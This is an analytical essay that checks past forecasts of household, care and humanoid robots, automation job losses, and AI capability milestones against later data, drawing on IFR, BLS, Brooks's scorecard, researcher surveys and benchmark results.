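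The same forecast included 37,500 robots to assist elderly and disabled people over the four years, or about 9,400 a year, up from 4,700 in 2015. That market does not seem to have grown as predicted. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) records 536 robots sold for care at home in 2024. The categories may not match exactly, but the gap is large. For every robot sold for care at home that year, companies sold about 36,000 for domestic tasks such as cleaning floors. Total sales of household robots therefore make the forecasters look about right and hide the shortfall in care.

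The federation strongly discourages comparing its reports from different years, because the sample of companies changes. For example, it first reported sales of 20.1 million consumer robots for 2024, then reported 34.2 million for 2025 and called this a rise of 37%, which implies a 2024 figure of about 25 million in the newer data. A change in the sample could therefore explain a forecast error of about 20%, but not the difference between thousands of care robots and hundreds.

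Robots in public places have spread more slowly than vacuums but much further than care robots. By the end of 2004, companies had installed about 25,000 professional service robots in total, only 20 of them for public relations. In 2025 alone, they sold almost 250,000. Nearly half of these moved goods. The next largest group worked in hospitality, mostly guiding people, giving information or letting someone attend by video. Growth has been uneven, with hospitality sales falling by 11% in 2024.

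Some of these machines are cheap to hire. Policy Horizons Canada's *AI could accelerate the development and deployment of robots* cites a robot that cleans public toilets for 40 hours a week at $1,000 a month. That is $5.68 an hour, below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The hourly figure excludes any staff time spent helping the robot or finishing the job, which would reduce the saving.

### Brooks's scorecard

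Rodney Brooks, whose verdicts on driverless taxis appear above, has kept a public record of dated predictions about robots since 1 January 2018. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum, and says the company has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. He promised to review his predictions every January until 2050.

Each prediction has one or more of three labels. "No earlier than" a year means the event will not happen before that year. "By" a year means it will have happened by then. "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050, when Brooks would be 95. As the dates pass, he marks each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for events that seem to have happened but in his view differ from what companies promised.

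Four of his predictions concern the work that people have long wanted household and care robots to do.

| Machine | Dates given in 2018 | Brooks's judgment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that can get around almost any American home | laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | nobody has demonstrated one that copes with clutter and even a single step |
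| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | no earlier than 2030, by 2040 | slow progress, though suction grippers are much better |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | no earlier than 2028 | no reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| Robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use 2028 | no plausible demonstration |

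These four rows contain seven "no earlier than" dates and only one "by" date. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the technology arrives before the given date. If nobody ever builds a robot that can help an elderly person wash, "no earlier than 2028" will be correct, as "no earlier than 2020" would have been. A "by" prediction is wrong if the technology arrives late or never, so a forecaster who gives both dates can be wrong in either direction.

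In July 2026 Brooks revised the scorecard, shortened its tables and judged seven predictions before their dates had passed. He judged six correct, all of them "no earlier than" predictions, including those for elder care and parcel delivery. The seventh was that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026, and he conceded that it was too optimistic. Progress in several of these fields had been slower than he hoped, but slow progress could make only the seventh prediction wrong, because it was the only one with a deadline.

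Brooks now openly calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", but he expects to mark them as "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036 because he wrote "no earlier than". In January he described his overall record as good but "a little too optimistic", although many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018.

However, he does not always treat these dates as limits. In July he wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated one. A lack of progress would make these predictions safer if the dates were lower limits, so they are in danger only if he meant roughly when the robots would arrive. On that reading, his errors are small so far. The wait for a demonstration has been at least 1.3 times as long as he forecast for parcel delivery, and at least 1.1 times as long for home navigation.

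A "no earlier than" date can still be informative if other people expect the event sooner. For example, SpaceX was aiming to land cargo on Mars by 2022 when Brooks wrote "no earlier than 2026". His date was closer than the company's, but still too early. Measuring how much better he did would require a probability from each side for the same year.

Brooks also grades his own predictions, which can make his record look better or worse than it would if an outsider graded it. He predicted that conversational agents that had long-term context and did not easily fall into repeated patterns would be in use by 2025. He marked this as too optimistic because, in his view, language models lack real long-term memory. Companies were already selling chatbots that stored notes from earlier conversations, so a more lenient judge might have counted the prediction as correct.

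### Humanoid robots in 2026

The boldest current forecasts are for humanoid robots. Brooks cites the head of one humanoid company, who expects these robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million homes.

World shipments are far smaller, though they are growing very quickly. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Counts for the first half of the year vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports 19,100 from one firm, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese vendors. Different definitions probably explain some of the spread. The IFR counted about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025,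 but included only those over 140 centimetres tall and meant for commercial or professional work.

If the last quarter of 2026 matches the third, shipments for the year will total about 54,000. To put 13 million robots in American homes by the end of 2030, companies would have to multiply shipments by about 3.6 every year for four years and send every robot to an American household. The required growth rate alone does not rule this out. Counterpoint found that shipments in the first half of 2026 were almost four times those of a year earlier, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC found a more than fivefold rise.

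Such growth is much harder to sustain once sales are large. Sales of household robots grew by about 19% a year between 2004 and 2015, judging from the IFR's figures. Brooks points out that SpaceX increased Falcon 9 launches by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for a complex technology. Where the robots are shipped is also a problem for the forecast, because the Chinese alliance suggests that almost all humanoid shipments are currently in China.

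Shipments are also a poor measure of how much work the robots do, because a robot that entertains visitors counts the same as one that works a full shift in a factory. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and other venues. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) shows an AgiBot robot demonstrating a tea ceremony at a theme park in Zhuhai. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year, more than any other company.

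The IFR said in September 2026 that most humanoid applications "remain specialized and often require human teleoperation", in which a person controls the robot remotely. It also saw no strong business case yet, particularly in industry. Its caution is significant because it is a trade body whose members want to sell robots. Some makers were equally cautious. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025 in which the head of Weave Robotics compared humanoids to the Newton, a handheld computer that Apple launched too early.

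People who expect faster progress point to a change in how engineers program robots. Engineers used to write separate instructions for each task and setting. Now they can train a single model on text, video and recordings of people guiding robots, and let it practise in simulation. A robot using the model can then attempt tasks nobody programmed. Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, suggests that teaching such a robot a task could become as simple as explaining and demonstrating it to a person.

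Developers have some experimental support for this. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that RT-2, a model that had learned from web images and text as well as robot data, succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor. In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed two-armed wheeled robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. Both companies ran their own tests. The second result matters more for household robots because every buyer's home is unfamiliar. If robots can learn general skills, how long people waited for hand-programmed robots may be a poor guide to how long they will wait for future ones.

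Brooks replies that developers are collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing. Video shows where a hand moves but not how hard it presses, and he thinks current training largely ignores the forces and inertia that matter when a robot touches something. He is confident of this for the next ten years, but less sure of his further argument that learning may be the wrong approach altogether. He forecasts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He allows that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so he could judge his forecast correct across a wide range of outcomes.

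The learning results are a good reason to expect robots, especially wheeled ones, to pick up and put away household objects sooner than the record of the past sixty years suggests. They are a weaker reason to bring forward forecasts for elder care, where the robot's body is as much of an obstacle as its software. Brooks estimates that the danger from a walking robot rises with roughly the cube of its weight, so one twice as heavy is about eight times as dangerous. Many makers have turned to lighter robots, but these are too weak to support a person getting out of bed. The usual emergency stop is also a problem, because cutting power to a robot that balances on two legs can make it fall on the person it is helping.

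## Forecasts of jobs lost to automation

A machine can work well and sell well without eliminating any jobs, so forecasts of job losses need to be checked separately. The most famous, that 47% of American jobs are at risk, comes from *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 working paper by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at the University of Oxford. Many readers took it to mean that nearly half of all jobs would disappear, which is not what Frey and Osborne estimated.

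### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Frey and Osborne started with O*NET, a US government database that describes the skills and activities each occupation involves. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, choosing only those they felt confident about. An occupation counted as automatable if the best computer-controlled equipment of the time could do all of its tasks, given enough data.

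They then chose nine O*NET measures of abilities and conditions that they thought made a job hard to automate, such as originality, persuasion, caring for others and finger dexterity. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort cases, to predict the 70 labels from these measures. The classifier gave each of the 702 occupations in their data a probability of being automatable. Cashiers scored 97%, retail salespersons 92% and drivers of heavy trucks 79%.

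Finally, Frey and Osborne classed every occupation above 70% as high risk and found that these occupations made up 47% of US employment. They wrote that machines might be able to do this work within some unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two".

The 47% is therefore the share of jobs in occupations that score above a cut-off. An occupation with a million workers adds all of those jobs to the total if it scores 71% and none if it scores 69%. The scores themselves are not shares of jobs, so the 97% for cashiers doesn't mean that 97 cashiers in 100 will be out of work. The method also leaves out machine costs, wages, and whether customers will buy more if prices fall. Frey and Osborne said they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", so their estimate is much closer to a capability forecast than to an impact forecast.

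Even specialists have blurred the difference. Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, describes the scores as probabilities that jobs "will be lost due to automation". Handel (2022), in *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, an article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), calls the 47% a forecast of a decline in the total number of jobs over 20 years. Such a decline would be far outside recent experience. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations, with 9% of jobs, shrank by about a quarter or more per decade, the rate at which an occupation loses 44% of its jobs in two decades.

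The 47% would be badly wrong as a forecast of total employment. The United States had 141.9 million jobs in 2010, according to BLS. A 47% fall over 20 years would leave about 75 million in 2030, but the number had risen 20% to 170.3 million by 2025, according to BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026). Frey and Osborne's actual claim is much harder to grade, because nobody has checked whether machines can now do every task in each of the high-risk occupations, and "perhaps a decade or two" from 2013 could mean as late as 2033.

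### Testing the scores against the 2010s

The scores could still be useful if the occupations Frey and Osborne rated most automatable were the ones that later shrank. Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested this by comparing the scores with BLS's ten-year projections from 2010.

BLS first projects the size of the population, the labour force and the economy. It then estimates how much each industry will produce and how many workers that will take, and divides those workers among occupations. In a simple example from Atalay, half of all workers are in manufacturing and half of those are production workers, so production workers make up 25% of the workforce. If manufacturing shrinks to 20% of the workforce and keeps the same mix of occupations, production workers fall to 10% of the workforce. In practice BLS also changes the mix when it expects technology to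 alter how an industry works.

Atalay sorted occupations into 100 groups and measured how much each group's share of the workforce changed from 2010 to 2019. The BLS projections explained 25.6% of the variation in these changes, and Frey and Osborne's scores explained 18.5%. Together they explained 33.9%, 8.3 percentage points more than the BLS projections alone. An index of how easily companies could move jobs abroad explained only 6.5% by itself.

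Frey and Osborne's ranking therefore contained information that the official projections had missed, although the two together left about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. The effect was also modest. Atalay's results imply that a group with a score of zero would typically have increased its share of the workforce by about 10% over the nine years, and that a group with a score of 100% would have lost about 12% of its share. Total employment grew by about 15% in that time, so even the group with a score of 100% would have ended the period with about as many jobs as it started with.

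Some of this success probably had little to do with new AI. The scores correlated at 0.79 with a measure of how routine each occupation was, and computers had been taking over routine work for decades. A forecaster who expected that trend to continue would have produced a similar ranking. Frey and Osborne also published their scores in 2013, after three of the nine years had passed.

Telemarketers show how a forecast can pick the right occupation for the wrong reason. Frey and Osborne gave them a score of 99%, whereas BLS projected in 2010 that their number would grow by 7% over the decade. It fell by almost half, but Handel reports that BLS researchers attributed the decline mostly to caller ID and to registers of people who did not want sales calls, not to automation. In its previous round, for 2008 to 2018, BLS had projected an 11% decline, and the actual decline was 51%.

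BLS did better on total employment. Its original table for that decade, *Employment by occupation*, projected 163.5 million jobs in 2020. The economy had 162.8 million in 2019, but the pandemic cut that to 153.5 million in 2020, so the projection was 6.5% too high for a reason unrelated to technology.

### Occupations that writers expected to shrink

Handel examined 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples of threatened work. Together they accounted for about a fifth of American jobs. Between 2008 and 2018 their employment rose by 7.5%, slightly faster than employment as a whole and close to the 7.8% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected.

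That close match resulted from large errors that cancelled out. For the 26 occupations with figures for both dates, the average absolute error in projected growth was about 15 percentage points. BLS projected that jobs moving freight and stock by hand would fall by 1%, but they rose by 28%. It projected a 3% fall in computer programming jobs, which fell by 41%. Eighteen of the 26 occupations grew more slowly than projected, partly because total employment grew by 6.6% instead of the expected 10.1%.

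Handel also compared occupations that older computing had already changed, such as ticket agents and tax preparers, with those it had barely affected, such as janitors and truck drivers. Employment rose by 2.7% in the first group and 13.9% in the second. So up to 2018, ordinary software and websites seem to have slowed job growth more than the robots and AI that had caused the alarm.

Handel's figures for 2018 and 2019 are now old enough to update for three of the largest occupations. The table gives jobs in millions.

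| Occupation | 2008 | 2018, as projected | 2018 | 2019 | 2029, as projected | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 3.55 | 3.68 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.34 | 3.11 in 2025 |
| Retail salespersons | 4.49 | 4.86 | 4.51 | 4.37 | 4.35 | 4.00 in 2025 |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 1.80 | 2.03 | 1.96 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.24 in 2024 |

The latest retail figures come from BLS's *Occupations with the largest job declines*. The number of cashiers fell by 14% in six years, almost twice the decline BLS had projected over ten years. The number of retail salespersons fell by 8.5%, although BLS had expected hardly any change. BLS says online shopping limits retail employment, and Handel adds self-checkout and mobile payments. None of these relies much on advanced AI.

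Truck driving jobs, by contrast, grew 10% between 2019 and 2024, to 2.24 million, according to BLS's *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*. BLS expects them to grow another 4% by 2034. Driverless trucks did not start commercial work until 2025, so these figures cannot show their effect. Total employment in the trucking industry, which employs about 40% of these drivers, held steady at 1.47 million between July and October 2026, BLS reports. Frey and Osborne put all three occupations at high risk, but so far only truck driving has grown, while the other two have shrunk.

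### Why many of the jobs survived

The simplest reason is that demand can grow faster than machines save labour. If robots halve the work per order in a warehouse but orders triple, the warehouse needs 50% more staff. Something like this probably happened to freight and stock movers, because online shopping created far more parcels. Handel suggests that automated investment services may similarly have widened the market for financial advice by making it affordable to more people. The number of human advisers grew by 30% from 2008 to 2018, almost exactly as BLS had projected.

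This protection can end. Warehouse employment will fall if online shopping stops growing while the robots keep improving. Interpreters and translators may already be losing this protection. Their number rose by 49% between 2008 and 2018, more than twice as much as projected, even as machine translation improved. BLS then projected another 20% growth by 2029. But they held 75,300 jobs in 2024, slightly fewer than in 2019, and BLS now says AI translation is reducing demand for them.

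Employers also redefine jobs when a machine takes over part of the work. Software can search legal documents much faster than lawyers can, but Handel cites a study by Dana Remus and Frank Levy that found lawyers spent only about 4% of their billed hours on this work. A firm that saves those hours may give its lawyers other work. Housekeepers spend a meaningful share of their time vacuuming, and companies have sold robot vacuums since 2002, yet the number of maids and housekeepers fell by only 0.3% from 2008 to 2018.

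A single job title can also cover people who do different work. Some estimates of the threat from driverless trucks counted three million drivers, but that category includes people who deliver goods locally and sell them on their routes. Only about 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and some drove cement mixers or other vehicles that rarely make the long motorway trips that are easiest to automate. Writers can also overestimate how many people do a job. One claimed that tax software had put hundreds of thousands of tax preparers' jobs at risk, but Handel found that the occupation had never employed as many as 100,000 people.

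Several of these reasons apply to radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a bleak outlook for radiologists' jobs over the next five to ten years, and an article in a leading radiology journal suggested that the specialty might soon disappear. AI did become good at reading scans, but radiologists do much else, and an ageing population needs more radiologists. Ten years later, the specialty still exists, and BLS projects that the number of radiologists will grow by 2.7% between 2024 and 2034.

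Handel's evidence is a limited guide to the future. The observed data end in 2019, before companies sold chatbots that could write and program. The figures for 2029 are BLS's own projections, so they cannot independently show that the bureau is right to expect gradual change. Frey and Osborne had already argued that such projections lag behind technology.

BLS states that its projections are "not intended to be a forecast". Its projection of 176.2 million jobs in 2035 assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and that the economy will be at full employment that year, so it is not evidence against mass unemployment from AI. BLS adds that its methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster than it has in the past.

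### The alarms of the 1960s and 1980s

People have worried about mass job losses from computers for almost as long as computers have existed. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that computers and automatic machines would need less and less human labour, so the country should guarantee everyone an income.

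Several years of high unemployment had made the argument persuasive. Congress held hearings, BLS ran a series of studies, and a presidential commission studied the subject for more than a year. It reported in 1966 that machines did eliminate particular jobs but that weak demand in the economy was the main reason for high unemployment. Its diagnosis held up well. As the economy grew, unemployment fell to 3.5% by the end of the decade, and public concern faded, as Handel recounts. By 2000, the number of employed Americans had nearly doubled.

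Because the memorandum gave no date or number, nobody can calculate its timing error. A later study, *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), by the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin, is easier to check. They used a model that records what each industry buys from every other industry and how much labour it needs. They ran it once with technology frozen at its 1980 level and again with computers and robots spreading quickly. In the second run, the economy of 2000 could produce the same goods and services with more than 20 million fewer workers than in the first.

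The 20 million figure was the difference in the number of workers needed by two imagined economies with the same output. The actual economy used much of the labour it saved to produce more. American employment rose from about 99 million in 1980 to about 137 million in 2000, when unemployment was 4%. A reader who took the figure as a forecast of unemployment would have made the same mistake as many readers of Frey and Osborne.

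In Leontief and Duchin's scenario of rapid automation, clerical workers fell from about 18% of the workforce in 1978 to about 11% in 2000. The actual share fell more slowly. In 2000 it was still between 14% and 18%, depending on which jobs statisticians counted as clerical. It reached about 11% only in the 2020s; on BLS's current definition, office and administrative workers held 11.4% of jobs in 2024. Counting from 1986, the change took roughly two and a half times as long as the scenario allowed. Definitions have changed since then, so this ratio is approximate, but it suggests that Leontief and Duchin identified the right occupation and expected the change much too soon.

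These cases are good evidence that displaced workers can find other work when machines take over some tasks and leave many others to people. They are weaker evidence about how workers would fare against a technology that could also do the new jobs as they appeared. Office workers of the 1980s could move into work that computers could not do, but such work may not remain if AI becomes much more capable, as some forecasts predict.

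### Jobs exposed to AI in 2026

In August 2026 BLS began sorting occupations by how exposed they are to AI. It combined three outside estimates of which tasks AI could do with two records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations fell into the highest category, including web developers and customer service representatives. The categories show where AI can help with or complete more of the work, and BLS did not present them as predictions of which jobs will disappear. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* calls any effect on employment "highly uncertain".

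Employment in occupations exposed to AI has started to lag. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) covers 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that BLS had flagged as exposed. Their employment fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. The net loss was only about 20,000 jobs, but rapid growth in medical secretary jobs partly offset heavier losses in other occupations.

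Some of the declines have been much faster than BLS expected. It projected that the number of customer service representatives would fall by 5.5% between 2024 and 2034, but its figures show a fall of 5.3% in the first year. It projected that the number of secretaries outside law, medicine and executive offices would fall by 1.6% over the decade, but it fell by 2.8% in a year. However, the number of insurance claims adjusters and investigators rose by 5.6% that year, although BLS had projected that AI would help reduce it by 5.1% over the decade. One year is too short to show a trend, and none of these figures separates the effect of AI from other causes, such as moving work abroad.

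If employers respond to AI by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing staff, young workers should be affected first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, the Banque de France (2026) similarly found that since late 2022, French employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others, with no visible fall in the total number employed.

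Canadian evidence is less consistent with AI as the cause of the decline in youth hiring. Statistics Canada found no broad sign that AI had substantially reduced hiring (reported by Head Topics, 2026, in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, so at least part of the decline must have another cause.

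## Forecasts of AI capability since 2016

Forecasts of AI capability are easier to check than forecasts of job displacement, which also depends on factors other than what machines can do. Since 2016, several groups have collected capability forecasts in large numbers. Most were short-range and covered less than five years. Forecasts about language, mathematics and programming often underestimated the pace of progress, but most forecasts about cars and household robots did not.

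### Milestones in the researcher surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who found the error in Armstrong and Sotala's data, has also led a series of surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first, in which 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks and several whole occupations. Grace and her colleagues combined the answers into a probability for each year. The table gives the year in which that probability reached 50% for eight of the forecasts, all made in mid-2016.

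| Milestone | Years ahead | Even-odds date | Outcome | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 3 | 2019 | not by 2023 | at least 2 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 4 | 2020 | 2019 | 0.9 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 6 | 2022 | not by 2023 | at least 1.2 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 8 | 2024 | 2021 | 0.6 |
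| Write a good high-school history essay | 10 | 2026 | around the end of 2022 | 0.7 |
| Drive trucks better and more cheaply than people | 11 | 2027 | on limited routes only | none yet |
| Do the same for retail sales | 15 | 2031 | not yet | none yet |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 34 | 2050 | 2025 | 0.3 |

The writer Scott Alexander gave the verdicts up to 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard contest for undergraduates. The best human score that year was 90.

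Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than forecast and six later, and concluded that the researchers had got it "just right". His conclusion depends on which median he used. He gave the forecast for the history essay as 2023 and called it exactly right, but Grace and colleagues published a combined forecast of 2026. Measured against the published forecasts, at least nine of the 11 milestones he marked as reached came early.

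Looking only at milestones that AI has reached leaves out the failures, however. A fairer test uses the 20 milestones that the researchers expected within ten years, whose dates have all passed. By Alexander's grading, AI had reached nine of them by 2023, seven clearly ahead of schedule or nearly so. It has probably reached several others since, such as translating as well as an untrained bilingual person. If the researchers were well calibrated, AI should have reached about ten of the 20 by the dates they gave even odds, and the true number is probably close to that.

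Milestones in language and programming tended to come earlier than forecast, while several involving games or robots came late. A general-purpose robot that can assemble any Lego set was forecast for late 2024, but no robot seems to have managed it yet. The forecast for truck driving is 2027, but it requires machines to do the whole occupation better and more cheaply than people. Driverless trucks now work on some motorway routes, which is only part of the job. Retail is further behind, since self-checkouts take payment but do not advise customers or stock shelves.

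The second survey, in the summer of 2022, looks much worse. Alexander found that by 2023, nine milestones had happened earlier than forecast and none later, but none could have been late yet because the earliest forecast date was 2024. Three of the nine had already happened when the survey began. For example, a program beat professional poker players in 2019, but the surveyed researchers forecast that milestone for 2027.

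The results for ChatGPT are better evidence. It came out three months after the survey ended, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five new milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Of the 29 milestones still unmet at the time of the survey, at least five arrived before the date by which the researchers gave them a 10% chance. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, about three would have done so, over a much longer period. But one product accounts for most of these early arrivals, so they are closer to a single surprise than to five independent ones.

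Alexander also noticed that the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. If nothing had changed, a good forecaster would have kept the same date, while someone who always answers "about six years" would have moved it six years later. The researchers surveyed in 2022 were halfway between the two, even though AI had progressed quickly since the earlier survey.

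*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier that date had been 2060, and it had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Forecasts for individual tasks changed by one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The longest forecast for a physical task was 17 years, for installing the electrical wiring in a new house.

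### A famous unsolved problem

The largest errors so far concern mathematics. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 22 years to routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem without human help. Their examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. When more than 1,000 researchers answered the survey again in December 2024, their median forecast for solving such a problem was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

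In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The wait was 21 months, compared with a forecast of about 29 years, giving a stretch factor of 0.06. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the judgment that AI has met this milestone does not depend on a single proof. It is less clear whether AI has met the journal-theorem milestone, because that milestone also requires the machine to devise the theorems, and people had posed these problems.

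Researchers had made a similar mistake before and corrected it. In 2016 they expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants in about 2050, but by 2022 they expected it in 2027, only two years later than it happened. They made no such correction for open problems. The median forecast for those may even have moved from 2050 to 2054 between the last two surveys, although different ways of combining the answers could explain the change.

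Other groups expected a solution sooner. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel of experts that answers new questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This condition is easier to meet than the one in the surveys, but the forecast still implies an even-odds date at least 14 years earlier. The median forecast correctly put the chance above 50%, but it did not indicate that the event was a year away.

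The median forecast on Metaculus' question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The question requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, so it will resolve later than the survey's version. Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the institute's panel in August 2025, gave the event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

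Low forecasts had a reasonable basis. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, or about 4% a year, which implies roughly a 9% chance over the period Todd was considering. But that record measured how fast people solve such problems, so it was weak evidence about machines. Todd also thought there might be a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having a new insight, but the gap turned out to be small, or at least AI crossed it quickly.

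### Experts and superforecasters

AI researchers know their field, but few have practice at forecasting. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions about other subjects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought both groups together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the answers to 38 are now known.

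The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group in the tournament assigned to the actual results of four AI tests. It covers results up to about three years after the tournament.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
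| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters may have done worse because they tend to expect little change. That is a good rule for most questions about politics, and the institute found that a formula that always predicted no change was at least as accurate as individual forecasters across the 38 questions, but AI benchmarks were among the exceptions.

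The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the superforecasters by a factor of 32 and the experts by a factor of 60. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

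The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel also misjudged AI progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the test's hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the forecast.

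A reader pointed out that the test behind this seemingly enormous error in years contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, but not all the same one, so together they had solved three. Todd's higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, may come from a different set of problems. The forecast was too low on either figure, but a test with so few problems is a poor way to measure how many years off it was.

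### FrontierMath and METR task length

Two other measures give clearer evidence. The first is FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, assembled by the research group Epoch AI. A model's score is the share of problems it solves. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd says he was more optimistic than most of the panel.

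He attributes part of his error to how benchmark scores grow. Early in a benchmark's life, they tend to multiply instead of rising by a fixed amount. If a model goes from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 12% after two more years, while doubling the score every six months gives 64%. Doubling must fail as scores approach 100%, but it would have been closer for most of the range.

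Not all forecasts underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. However, many of them had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced that its o3 model scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that the median forecast made before that announcement was lower than the score already reached by the end of 2024. The accuracy of forecasts for the same question and closing date therefore depended on whether people had seen the o3 result.

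The survey's 421 respondents were nearly right on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Their forecasts were too low on two other tests. They predicted 62% on Cybench, which uses cybersecurity competition tasks, and the result was 82%. They predicted 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and the result was 72.6%. Their forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in software. They predicted 88%, and the best score was 80.9%. Most respondents followed AI closely, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. That half forecast the benchmarks no better than the rest.

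Percentage scores on a test are hard to relate to real work, so the evaluation group METR measures AI in human working time. It gives models software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The METR task length is the point where the curve crosses a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. If a model has a 50% task length of five hours, it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert five hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. Its 80% task length will be shorter.

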